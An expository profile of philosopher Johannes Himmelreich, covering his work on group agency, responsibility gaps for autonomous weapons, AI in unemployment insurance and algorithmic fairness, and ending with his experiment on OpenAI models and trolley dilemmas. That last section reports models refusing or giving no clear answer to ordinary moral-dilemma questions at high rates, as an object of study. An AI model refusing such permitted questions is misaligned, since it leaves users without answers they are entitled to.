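# Johannes Himmelreich: a philosopher's path from the theory of agency to AI in government

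## Who is Johannes Himmelreich, and what was he trained in?

Johannes Himmelreich is a philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and on how governments should use and govern it. He is an associate professor in the Department of Public Administration and International Affairs at the Maxwell School, the school of public affairs at Syracuse University in New York State. Public administration is both the work of government agencies and their officials and the academic field that studies them. The Cairo Review's page *Johannes Himmelreich* calls him "a philosopher who teaches and works in a policy school".

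The outline of his career, mostly from the Maxwell School's profile *Johannes Himmelreich*, runs as follows:

- 2010: BA in philosophy and economics, Bayreuth, Germany
- 2011: MSc in philosophy and public policy, London School of Economics (LSE)
- 2015 or 2016: PhD in philosophy, LSE
- 2015–17: postdoctoral fellow, Humboldt University, Berlin
- 2017–19: postdoctoral fellow, Stanford University, with work at Apple on the ethics of autonomous systems
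- since autumn 2019: Syracuse University, first as assistant professor

LSE and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's staff page *Johannes Himmelreich* give 2015 as the year of his doctorate, while Maxwell gives 2016. The later year may be when the degree was formally awarded. Humboldt's course catalogue for summer 2016 lists him without a title, while most of his colleagues have "Dr." before their names.

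His supervisor at LSE was Christian List, who had written *Group Agency* (2011) with the philosopher Philip Pettit, a book on whether organisations can think and act in their own right. Half of Himmelreich's thesis was about that question.

### The doctoral thesis

In *Agency as difference-making* (2015), Himmelreich asks what it takes for any entity, human or otherwise, to be responsible for something. He splits this into the questions of which entities are agents of the right kind and what relation must hold between an agent and an action for the agent to be responsible for it.

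On agents he takes what he calls a permissive view: groups and artificially intelligent systems "may be agents in the sense required for responsibility".

A football club is an example of a group agent, an organisation that has aims and acts in its own right. The club wants promotion, buys a striker and owes the bank for its stadium. It still owes that debt after the directors who voted for it are gone, and the bank seeks repayment from the club. List and Pettit, as *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises them, take such groups to be "unified rational agents over and above their individual members". Anyone dealing with a group, or judging its responsibility, therefore has to consider the attitudes of the group as a single agent.

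*Five elements of group agency* (2023) sets a fairly demanding standard for a group to count as an agent, which a football club meets but a busload of passengers does not. The group must act flexibly as its goals require. Its members must go along with this intentionally, if not always voluntarily, guided by an authorised spokesperson or by a voice they construct, for example through a voting procedure. The group must also be able to make and honour commitments.

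Whether a company is an agent matters when its product kills someone, because no single employee may have done enough wrong to be blamed. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine or an organisation does harm and no one is responsible, though a person who did the same would be. If the company is itself an agent, it can be held responsible, and the law in many countries already treats companies this way.

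The abstract of Himmelreich's thesis, which is about agency in general, mentions AI systems in a single phrase. The phrase shows that his theory could include machines, but not that he planned to study them. He has kept this position, and the Maxwell School now lists corporations, states and autonomous systems together as things that, on his view, can be morally responsible for what they do.

The other half of the thesis is about actions. Himmelreich claims that responsibility requires causation, and that the relation that makes an agent responsible for an action is itself causal. As the title indicates, he has difference-making causes in mind. A difference-making cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, and with which it would. Suppose a neighbour agrees to water your plant while you are away, forgets, and the plant dies. Her forgetting is a difference-making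 cause of the plant's death because the plant would have lived if she had watered it.

The example also shows that a simple test of difference-making counts far too many omissions as causes. The plant would have lived if the prime minister had watered it, too, but nobody thinks that the prime minister killed it. Himmelreich was still working on this problem eight years later, in a 2023 paper titled "What Killed Your Plant? Profligate Omissions and Weak Centering".

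*The Causal and the Moral*, an earlier doctoral thesis from MIT, starts from a view close to Himmelreich's, that causing is a particular way of making a difference and that this makes the concept of cause useful for moral theory. But it argues against what it calls the received view, that being responsible for something requires causing it.

A case with two people brings out the difficulty. Two guards must each press a button to close a floodgate, and neither bothers. For each guard taken alone, pressing would have changed nothing, since the other did not press. So neither made a difference, yet both seem to blame. A defender of the causal view can answer that the pair made the difference. That answer sounds odd for two strangers and much better for the board of a company, which may well be an agent. The two halves of Himmelreich's thesis support each other at this point: the more willing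 one is to count groups as agents, the fewer harms are left without an agent who made the difference. (He published a paper on difference-making and responsibility in hierarchical groups in 2024.)

### Early papers on groups and on science

Himmelreich first presented his doctoral topic to outsiders through the example of the state, the hardest of the everyday candidates for group agency. *Collective agency* (2013), subtitled "can the state be a group agent?", is a poster for an LSE research festival. It was meant for a wider public with academic interests, not for philosophers, and aimed only to clarify the question, show why it matters, and suggest how one might answer it systematically. The state has spokespeople and signs treaties, but it is a harder case than the football club because most of its members never chose to join.

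His 2015 article is about whether communities of scientists discover more when their members search in different ways. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon had built a computer model of this in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, first published in 2009. The model is a grid of 101 by 101 squares whose edges wrap round. Each square stands for one approach to a research topic, with its own questions, instruments, methods and background theories, and its height represents the approach's significance. The grid is mostly flat, with two hills, and simulated scientists search for both peaks. "Controls" climb when they are on a hill and otherwise walk straight ahead, with an occasional random turn. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that even small steps towards a more diverse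 community make it massively more productive.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, checked this by trying two strategies that are, if anything, stupider than the controls. "Foliators" walk in a straight line for ever and ignore the hills. Because the grid wraps round, a line at almost any angle eventually crosses every square. "Random walkers" stagger about until they hit a hill and then go straight up. With ten scientists of one kind in each run, the results were these:

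| Strategy | Runs that found both peaks | Mean steps needed | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls (Weisberg and Muldoon's figures) | 95% | 6,075 | 2,553 |
| Foliators | 99.8% | 1,855 | 1,430 |
| Random walkers | 98.9% | 249 | 141 |

The random walkers have an advantage over the controls because they can follow the slope directly, while the controls must find it by trial and error. Alexander and colleagues doubted that this could explain a 24-fold gap, so they read the original code and found a mistake in the controls. According to the published description, a control on flat ground keeps walking. In the program, a "greater than or equal to" sign was in the wrong test, so a control on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Two of the three original strategies were implemented incorrectly, and the apparent benefit of diversity came largely from these errors.

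The three philosophers accept that dividing scientific work avoids repetition, uses unequal talents, and is necessary for projects too big for one person, but they deny that this model adds a further reason to divide it. They also extended the model to more rugged landscapes with many more dimensions. There, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, and scientists may have no way of knowing whether those circumstances hold. The Scopus database lists 61 citations of the paper by Alexander and colleagues. A first version dates from a stay by Himmelreich at the Australian National University.

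In 2017 he came back to group agents with "The Paraphrase Argument Against Collective Actions", in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. The sentence "We lifted the piano" seems to describe something a group did. An individualist will reply that it is shorthand for saying that each of us did something that helped lift the piano, and nobody else did. If every sentence about a group's actions can be paraphrased this way, then the way we talk does not commit us to believing in actions by groups as such. Himmelreich called this strategy "untenable" and offered three counterexamples. Kirk Ludwig, whose account he was criticizing, set them out and answered them in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017).

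The first counterexample is a court in which three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it, and whether due process was followed. The court decides each question by majority and can find the defendant guilty only if the answer to all three is yes.

Judge 1 is unconvinced only about due process, Judge 2 only about the breach, and Judge 3 only about the validity of the contract. Each point therefore passes by two votes to one, and the court finds the defendant guilty even though no judge thinks the defendant is guilty. If "the judges found the defendant guilty" means that each judge did so, the sentence is false, although the court did reach that finding.

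Ludwig replies that the argument uses "find" for both a judge's private opinion of the evidence and an official finding, which no judge could make alone. He adds that Himmelreich simplified the paraphrase. In Ludwig's own version, each judge performs an act, and these acts together make up the finding. "Judge 1 found the defendant guilty" would require Judge 1's act alone to make up the finding. So the sentence about the three judges can be true even though the sentences about each judge are false.

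Himmelreich also argued that because the court convicts on purpose and no judge intends a conviction, some agent besides the judges must intend it. Ludwig rejects the claim about the judges. He argues that by agreeing to the procedure, each judge intends that they will together convict if the votes fall that way. This seems right, since a judge who accepts majority rule intends its results, including verdicts she would not have reached on her own.

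In one of the two remaining counterexamples, which comes from the philosopher Ned Block, the citizens of China control a body by pushing buttons in a pattern that reproduces the workings of a human mind. The body butters a slice of toast, though no citizen butters anything. The other counterexample is a hive mind, whose parts may be too simple to count as agents. Ludwig answers that these are not cases of group action. If having a mind is a matter of being organised in the right way, as functionalists believe, then the whole system is one individual agent, and sentences about it don't need the paraphrase.

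Ludwig's reply may win him the dispute about sentences, but it grants, for the sake of argument, that many people can make up a single agent. The permissive view in Himmelreich's thesis depends on just that claim, so a functionalist could accept the whole reply and still believe in group agents. The examples of the toast and the hive don't settle whether a real court or company has the right kind of organisation.

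### Berlin, 2015–17

By the time the paraphrase paper appeared, Himmelreich held a research and teaching post in the political philosophy and environmental ethics group at Humboldt University in Berlin. His staff page listed his fields as the theory of action, the philosophy of the social sciences, social ontology (the study of what groups and institutions are), theories of causation, decision theory, and parts of moral philosophy, political philosophy and the philosophy of mind. The list doesn't include technology, and it suggests he was still working out the ideas of his doctorate.

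He taught classes on ethics and political philosophy. One was an undergraduate seminar in the summer of 2016, "Hard Choices and Transformative Experiences", which he described in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's annotated course catalogue, the *Kommentiertes Vorlesungsverzeichnis* (2016). It dealt with choices such as whether to have children, or whether to become an actor or a consultant. According to decision theory, people should weigh how good each outcome would be by how likely it is. That works badly if you cannot know what parenthood is like until you are a parent, and worse if it will change what you care about. The seminar first identified such choices, then covered the tools of decision theory, and then whether those tools can give satisfactory guidance.

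Meanwhile, he had begun to write about public policy. He published on whether states may buy and sell the provision of asylum, and in 2017 his short essay on the subject, "Asyl zu Verkaufen" ("Asylum for Sale"), appeared in a German collection. The same year he left Berlin for an ethics fellowship at Stanford.

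## How did he come to work on the ethics of AI?

Himmelreich's first post connected with AI was an Interdisciplinary Ethics Fellowship at Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which he held from 2017. Apple University, the company's internal school, supported the fellowship. According to LSE, he was to spend part of his time there studying the ethical questions raised by automated systems and machine learning, under the guidance of the political philosopher Joshua Cohen. The Maxwell School says he also taught ethics at Apple and consulted on the ethics of technology for two unnamed Fortune 500 companies.

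His interest in the subject seems to predate his job at Apple, though the evidence, a date in a bibliography, is thin. His paper "Responsibility for Killer Robots" appeared in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in 2019, but its bibliography gives October 2015 as the date when he consulted a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on such weapons. He finished his thesis that year.

In *AI Boost or Bust?*, a Syracuse University profile of him, Himmelreich says he likes issues that touch on emerging social topics or use new methods. Computation and AI attract him because "so many changes coming into philosophy today are from these areas". His earlier work suggests a further reason, though this is an inference. He had spent years asking whether a company can act and who is responsible for what it does, and he could ask the same questions about machines without learning a new field. A World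 Economic Forum biography from his Stanford years describes him as interested in "whether agency can be found outside the human domain".

### Who answers for a killer robot?

An autonomous weapon, or "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In Himmelreich's example, a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone misidentifies a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender as a legitimate target and bombs them. If a person had selected the target, that person would probably be responsible, but the drone selected it.

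The worry that nobody is responsible in such cases goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias argued that makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what a learning machine will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) drew a harsher conclusion for war. He holds that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". The programmers may not be responsible if they gave fair warning of the machine's limits, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices are theirs. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. He rules out holding the machine itself responsible because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish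 it.

That leaves the commanding officer. Sparrow grants that if an autonomous weapon were merely unpredictable, like long-range artillery, the officer who ordered its use would accept the risk of hitting the wrong place and be responsible when that happened. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks, the officer doesn't control the choice and can't fairly be blamed for it. Since blaming nobody would be unfair to the dead, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

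Himmelreich knew of no exact definition of a responsibility gap in this literature, so he wrote one. There is a gap if and only if:

- a merely minimal agent does something,
- no one is responsible for it, and
- a human being who had done it would be responsible.

A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be morally responsible. This condition excludes floods and landslides, which also kill people, but Himmelreich admits in a footnote that it doesn't exclude animals. A bear that kills a hiker would therefore leave a responsibility gap too.

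He assumes that autonomous weapons are merely minimal agents, which is surprising given the permissive view of agents in his thesis. If the weapons themselves could be responsible, there would be no responsibility gap to argue about. The most likely explanation is that he wanted to grant his opponents as much as possible. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that such gaps are bad and that responsibility requires control, so the only claim he rejects is that the commander lacks control.

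His definition of control, which he calls "robust tracking control", is close to the idea of difference-making in his thesis. A commander has control over an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

This standard is demanding because it covers "all relevantly similar situations", so the outcome has to follow the order even if, say, the wind were a little stronger. Himmelreich points out that this strictness favours the other side, since it makes it harder for a commander to count as in control. A rival account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, instead requires the weapon to respond to moral reasons.

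A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time has robust tracking control over the bombing. The commander of the patrolling drone has no such control over the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation the drone might have picked another target or none. But Himmelreich thinks she does control the more abstract outcome that the drone bombs some target or none. He calls this a probabilistic outcome, and the bombing of these soldiers a particular outcome. He argues that her control over the probabilistic outcome is enough to meet the control requirement for responsibility.

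He supports this with two stories. In Random Killing, a killer with two victims at his mercy starts a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. Victim 1 dies. The killer had no control over which victim would die, but he is obviously responsible.

Unlike the killer, the commander may not mean harm. So in Failed Rescue, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is risky. It fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team may have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer for the decision to take the risk.

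The killer's machine in one story is certain to kill somebody, but most of the drone's patrols in the other may harm nobody who shouldn't be harmed. Himmelreich doesn't say how unlikely a harm can be and still count as part of what the commander controls.

### Is control over sending the weapon enough?

Taken literally, "the drone bombs some target or none" is true whatever anyone does, even if the drone never leaves its hangar, so nobody can control it. Himmelreich avoids this by including deployment in the outcome, so that the drone goes out and bombs some target or none. But he also treats outcomes as sets of possible worlds, and the set of worlds in which the drone goes out and bombs something or nothing is the set in which it goes out. Controlling this outcome therefore means controlling whether the drone goes out, and Sparrow never denied that the commander controls that. Sparrow says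 that whoever sends the weapon accepts the risk, but argues that this is not enough.

Himmelreich's argument is better when he speaks of risk. If tests show that the drone bombs surrendering soldiers on one mission in 500, the commander's order raises the chance of such a bombing from zero to 0.2%, and would do so in all similar situations. With a worse drone, the chance might be 20%. She imposes this risk on other people by giving the order, and she can be asked to justify doing so.

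Sparrow agrees that an officer who accepts the risk of a stray artillery shell is responsible for the deaths it causes. So he needs to explain why the officer would not be responsible when a machine chooses the wrong target. His reason is that orders influence what the machine does without determining it, but he admits that the sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious".

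He also compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions to be under their commander's control and are too young to be responsible. He says that when they kill civilians, no one is responsible. Himmelreich seems to be right on this point, though most people would surely conclude the opposite, that a man who gives a ten-year-old a rifle bears more responsibility.

His own view has a cost, though, which he sets out as a trilemma. These three claims cannot all be true:

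- The commander does not control the bombing of these soldiers.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of these soldiers.

Other philosophers have rejected each of them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a weaker notion of control, under which the commander does control the bombing. People who believe in moral luck deny that responsibility requires control, as do those who trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. On the latter view, a drunk driver who could not have braked in time is still responsible for the crash because he could have stayed sober.

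Himmelreich holds that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, but not for the bombing of these soldiers. He thinks that if we feel she is responsible for the bombing, we are right that she has something to answer for, but we can't rely on that feeling to identify what it is.

This fits badly with his definition of a gap. The drone bombed these soldiers, a pilot who had done the same would be responsible for it, and Himmelreich says that the commander is not. Unless somebody else is responsible, there is a gap. His one possible answer is his suggestion that "she is responsible for their deaths" might still be true, even though her responsibility rests on her control over a risk. Whether that works depends on what such sentences mean, which he doesn't settle.

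Without it, he has shown that somebody must answer when the drone kills the wrong people, but not that somebody is responsible for everything it does. Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and the reasons for the killing. The commander can tell them why she sent the drone, but she may have no idea why it targeted their son.

An opponent can also set aside control and argue that the commander could not have known what would happen. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee mistakes, that armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail, and that we expect more foresight from people when the stakes are high and they decide for others. He doesn't consider these replies conclusive.

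He extends the reply to weapons with bad intentions, which is closer to Sparrow's original case. Sparrow's aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers it knew were surrendering, perhaps to avoid having to guard them or to avenge other robots. The reply is weaker here. Tests can show how often a drone misidentifies a target, but it is hard to see how they could show how often it will want revenge, especially if it keeps learning after the tests.

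Himmelreich uses "responsible" to mean at least answerable, so the commander must explain her decision and perhaps apologise. She may also be to blame, depending on what evidence she had and whether she was reckless or negligent. His argument removes one objection to autonomous weapons but doesn't amount to a defence of them, since he thinks they raise other serious moral problems.

### Later critics

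Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, agree that there are no responsibility gaps, but they think the idea is incoherent. Either the harm was an accident and nobody deserves blame, or somebody could have prevented it earlier and is indirectly to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, had already named designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as candidates for indirect blame.

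Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Sparrow's and Himmelreich's use of human beings as the standard for machines. Himmelreich's definition depends on whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a young child is a better comparison for some purposes.

They worry about a "control gap", which opens when a machine or an organisation can cause harm but lacks the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. They say we have a duty to close such gaps, for instance through human control or safety engineering, until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a useful addition to Himmelreich's account. He says that the commander must answer for the risk she takes, but gives no general limit on how large it may be.

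Miller (2025) accepts that leaders who knowingly deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible if it does unjust harm, but he also holds designers, manufacturers and operators responsible. Himmelreich had set these people aside to concentrate on the commander, so the two views are compatible. Miller still wants to prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop altogether, which is consistent with believing that somebody is always responsible for what a weapon does.

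Gong (2025) would assign responsibility mainly to people who deliberately used their control to create an uncontrolled situation and expected to benefit personally. Himmelreich's commander meets the first condition when she sends the drone out. But she may expect no personal benefit, and it would be strange if that freed her of responsibility.

Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be liable for what their subordinates do, and some people propose applying it to autonomous weapons. Oimann points out in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* that the doctrine was originally meant to govern dealings between human beings.

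### Chains of command

The 2019 paper is about a single commander and a single drone. *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups* (Himmelreich, 2023) is about organisations with many ranks and human subordinates. It begins with Chris Gueffroy, a twenty-year-old whom East German border guards shot at the Berlin Wall in February 1989. Courts later convicted both soldiers and party leaders. But if one soldier had refused to fire, another would have done it. The same may be true of the officers who passed on the order, so it can look as if hardly anyone made a difference.

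His solution is to distinguish outcomes more finely. In his example, Anne orders her soldiers to shoot an innocent man, Collin. Bert shoots him, and Ben would have done so if Bert had refused. Bert makes no difference to whether Collin dies, but he makes a difference to whether Bert is the one who kills him. Anne makes a difference to whether someone shoots Collin on her order, though not to which soldier does it. Bert's outcome is one of the ways Anne's can come about. Anne therefore has more control than Bert and, other things being equal, more responsibility.

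Anyone makes a difference to an outcome whose description names him, so this can look like a trick. Himmelreich grants that the descriptions may appear contrived, but he thinks they capture something real, because Bert can refuse to take part in the killing even though he cannot stop it. He is surely right about that. But Bert's responsibility also depends on other things, such as what he knew and intended, and Himmelreich says that control is only part of what makes someone responsible.

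The paper is about people, but one can replace Bert with a drone. Anne keeps her share of the responsibility, while the drone, on the assumptions of the 2019 paper, cannot bear Bert's. Some responsibility is therefore lost when machines replace soldiers, though perhaps less than Sparrow feared, because Anne already had the larger share.

But soldiers in the field often know more than their commanders about what is happening. Himmelreich concedes that if one person has the control and another has the knowledge, it may be hard to find anyone who is fully responsible. He sounds less confident here than he did in 2019, when he argued that commanders can foresee mistakes.

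### Self-driving cars and military AI

Himmelreich was similarly interested in risk when he wrote about self-driving cars. Much of the debate about these cars was about the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. The equivalent question for self-driving cars is whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a crash.

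In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from his Stanford years, Himmelreich doubts that trolley cases will come up much, because the car would have to be so out of control that somebody must die, yet controlled enough to determine who. He also complains that the trolley problem is framed as a matter of individual moral judgment, when people reasonably disagree and need politics to settle it. He thinks safety standards and trade-offs between risks matter more.

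Ordinary encounters on the road also raise ethical questions, such as how a self-driving car lets a pedestrian know that it has seen her. Some people want cyclists to carry transponders so that the cars can detect them. Himmelreich compares this to a clothes shop telling its customers to lose weight. In 2018 he made the case for paying attention to everyday driving to a wider public, in *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*.

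A 2022 paper, "No Wheel but a Dial", argues that passengers should have a say in how their car drives. The matter could still be left to politics, since a law could set limits and let passengers choose within them.

He returned to military AI in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The company had made the promise in 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone video for intelligence. Defense One's *What Google’s return to defense AI means* (2025) quotes an email from Himmelreich, who says that military and surveillance technology "aren't bad or unethical as such". He writes that supporting national security in the right way is "incredibly important" and "arguably the ethical thing to do", and that Google's original ban was probably "overly zealous".

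Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that it was no surprise if people working on a general-purpose technology felt uneasy about helping the military find targets. Himmelreich's remark is compatible with his killer robots paper but goes well beyond it. In the paper, he argues that commanders must answer for the weapons they deploy, but he leaves open whether a technology company should help build them.

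## What does a philosopher do in a school of public administration?

The Maxwell School teaches future public officials and houses many of Syracuse University's social scientists, so Himmelreich works among political scientists, sociologists and economists. It hired him in autumn 2019 as a tenure-track assistant professor, a probationary post that can become permanent, to teach ethics, including the ethics of data science and new technologies. He became an associate professor in 2025. The school still called him an assistant professor that February, and its *In the News* page about him includes its announcement of promotions for 2025–26. He is also affiliated with the philosophy department and the iSchool, Syracuse's school of information studies.

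Syracuse University's *Amid the Rapid Rise of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes Himmelreich in a group of Maxwell scholars who apply the tools of the social sciences to new technology. Some of his papers since 2019 do this, but he has also continued to write about causation and group minds.

### Teaching and editing

He regularly teaches two courses, "Philosophy and Ethics of Data Science" in the spring and "Public Administration and Democracy" usually in the summer. In 2022 his department gave him its award for teaching excellence.

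In 2021 Himmelreich and Joshua Cohen, who had guided his work at Apple, published "Teaching Moral Reasoning", a plan for a class on the trolley problem. Himmelreich had complained about the use of the problem in debates on self-driving cars, where people treated it as a model of real decisions, but the class uses it to practise giving reasons.

Their class begins with the driver of a runaway tram, who must steer towards either five people or one. Most people think he may steer towards the one. Later the students meet a surgeon who could save five patients by using the body of a healthy person. Students who justified the driver's choice only by saying that five is more than one must now explain why that reason doesn't also justify the surgeon's. The class ends with real cases, such as a choice the aid organisation CARE faced in Rwanda.

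Since autumn 2025 he has also directed an undergraduate minor in AI policy, worth 18 credits and open to students from all 13 of the university's schools and colleges. The Maxwell School's *AI Policy Undergraduate Minor* page lists questions students will explore, such as whether to ban chip exports to China and whether an AI can have rights. In the school's *Himmelreich Talks to Syracuse.com About the AI Policy Minor*, he says the minor is meant to teach students to think critically about AI's applications, not to create or use it. Students must still take at least one course in programming, data science or mapping software.

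Himmelreich is also one of seven editors of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), for which he co-wrote a chapter on AI and structural injustice. Two of the other editors are close colleagues. Baobao Zhang teaches in the minor, and Matthew Young is a scholar of public administration with whom Himmelreich wrote a prize-winning article on AI and "administrative evil" and a study of unemployment insurance.

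### Finding mistakes in unemployment insurance

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance, and the rules vary by state and change often. Officials therefore make mistakes, paying some people too much and others too little, or paying nothing to people who qualify.

In *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance* (2022), Young, Himmelreich and two computer scientists, Danylo Honcharov and Sucheta Soundarajan, tested whether machine learning could find such errors and asked whether governments should use it for that purpose.

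The second question arises because the two kinds of mistake are hard to reduce together. Suppose an office scores each claim by how likely it is to be valid, and pays those above a cutoff. If it raises the cutoff, it will pay fewer people who don't qualify, but turn away more who do. More accurate decisions could reduce both mistakes. American politicians have mostly worried about paying people who don't qualify. They began a "war on fraud and error" in the 1970s, and Congress has since passed several laws that press states to pursue overpayments, but none that do the same for underpayments.

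The data came from the US Department of Labor, whose auditors check a random sample of claims from every state. Young and colleagues used about 780,000 audited claims from 2002 to 2018, with 228 pieces of information on each. The auditors found no error in 81% of the claims, an overpayment in 9.6% and an underpayment in 7.6%. The rest had errors that didn't affect payment.

Young and colleagues trained seven models on 80% of the claims and tested them on the rest. Four were deep learning models, the kind of AI that was getting most of the attention, but CatBoost did best overall. CatBoost builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It can also rank the pieces of information by how much they affected its predictions, which makes the model easier for an agency to explain.

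Even CatBoost put only 82% of the claims in the right category, and labelling every claim "no error" would have been right 81% of the time. Because errors are rare, a model can score well while hardly ever predicting one. Young and colleagues separately tried two remedies. They penalised mistakes on the rarer categories more heavily, and they added made-up claims resembling those in the rarer categories to the training data.

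| How they trained CatBoost | Overpayments found | Overpayment flags that were right | Underpayments found | Underpayment flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 49% | 74% | 17% | 69% |
| Heavier penalties | 82% | 34% | 50% | 24% |
| Added synthetic claims | 45% | 68% | 18% | 55% |

With heavier penalties, the model found three times as many underpayments, but it also flagged 47% of the claims that had nothing wrong with them. An agency that corrected payments automatically from these flags would cause chaos. If it only used them to choose which claims to audit, they would be useful, since 24% is still three times the rate at which auditors find underpayments by picking claims at random.

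Young and colleagues answer yes to both of their questions, with conditions. They recommend that auditors use AI to help choose claims instead of relying on random samples, but think that using it without human oversight would be unwise and possibly wrong. They also argue that seemingly technical choices, such as how heavily to penalise each mistake, are choices about public values. The table supports this argument because it shows that an agency that cared only about overpayments could choose a model that misses five out of six underpayments and never notice.

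Giving up random samples would be a problem, though, because the model learned from them, and a state that audited only the claims its model flagged would have no good way to find out what the model was missing. The state would do better to add the AI's choices to a random sample than to replace the sample with them. Young and colleagues themselves note that the rules may lead auditors to look harder for overpayments. If so, the model has learned what auditors tend to find, which isn't quite the same as what claimants were owed.

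According to the paper's list of contributions, Himmelreich helped conceive it, write it and supervise the work, while the computer scientists did the programming and analysis. So he probably contributed mainly to the argument about values. He still holds to that argument. "The challenge is to figure out which mistakes are you more willing to accept", he told Syracuse University about AI in disability benefits. He thinks AI is well suited to sorting cases by difficulty, so that officials can spend more time on the hard ones.

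Young and colleagues also say that underpayment rates should be the same for all protected groups, such as races and sexes, but they report no results by group. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why this is hard to check for combinations of groups, such as gay Roma women in Hungary. A few attributes can produce 2,592 combinations, many with hardly anyone in them, and a model's accuracy for a group of one person is either 100% or 0%. One existing method deals with this by setting a lower standard for smaller groups, which leaves the smallest with no protection. Himmelreich and colleagues instead ask whether the model is good enough for every group, and allow for how little data there is. If it is right for 70% of a group of 25 people, its true accuracy for that group is probably between 55% and 85%. An "optimist" would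 call the model fair up to a standard of 85%, because the data don't rule that out, while a "pessimist" would certify only 55%. The optimist's test could in theory tempt developers to avoid collecting data that might count against them, although this didn't happen in trials on 18 standard datasets. The paper appeared in a conference volume in 2025.

### Do reasoning models become utilitarians?

By 2026 Himmelreich was running experiments himself. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had given two dilemmas to o1-mini, an OpenAI "reasoning model" that works through a problem before it answers, and to GPT-4o, which answers directly. In both, you must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a tram. In the trolley case, you divert the tram by pulling a lever, while in the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a large person off a bridge. Utilitarians, who judge actions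 by how much good they do overall, would generally make the sacrifice. The reasoning model chose it far more often than GPT-4o, and Pfeffer and his co-authors wondered whether smarter models become more utilitarian.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and two other models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the code. Himmelreich sent each dilemma in its original wording to each model 1,000 times and at first found the same pattern. GPT-4o's answer was to pull the lever 30% of the time, while o3-mini's was to pull it every time.

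But the original wording names the trolley problem without describing it, and it asks for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"). So he tried three other versions, which swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", described the scene, or asked whether the act was morally permissible. He sent 100 requests for each combination, including the original wording again. These are the percentages of utilitarian answers:

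| Dilemma and model | Original | Order swapped | Described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley: o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley: o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
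| Footbridge: o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's score on the trolley case rose from 14% to 99% or 100% when Himmelreich described the scene or asked about permissibility. With the original wording, the model refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. He concludes that its low score came from safety refusals, not a moral objection to pulling the lever. This seems right, since it almost always answered the other two versions.

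He also cites GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model whose answers nearly always favored pulling the lever. This is weaker evidence because, as he notes, the model may simply tend to answer yes to questions about trolleys. When he asked whether one should *not* pull the lever, it answered yes 91% of the time.

The footbridge results are messier, and Himmelreich calls the original finding "partially confirmed". Of the reasoning models, o3-mini refused to answer the original question 86% of the time and o3 55%. Once he described the scene, they would push the person 71% and 43% of the time, respectively, while the other two models never would. But o3 hardly ever called pushing permissible, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest score on this dilemma.

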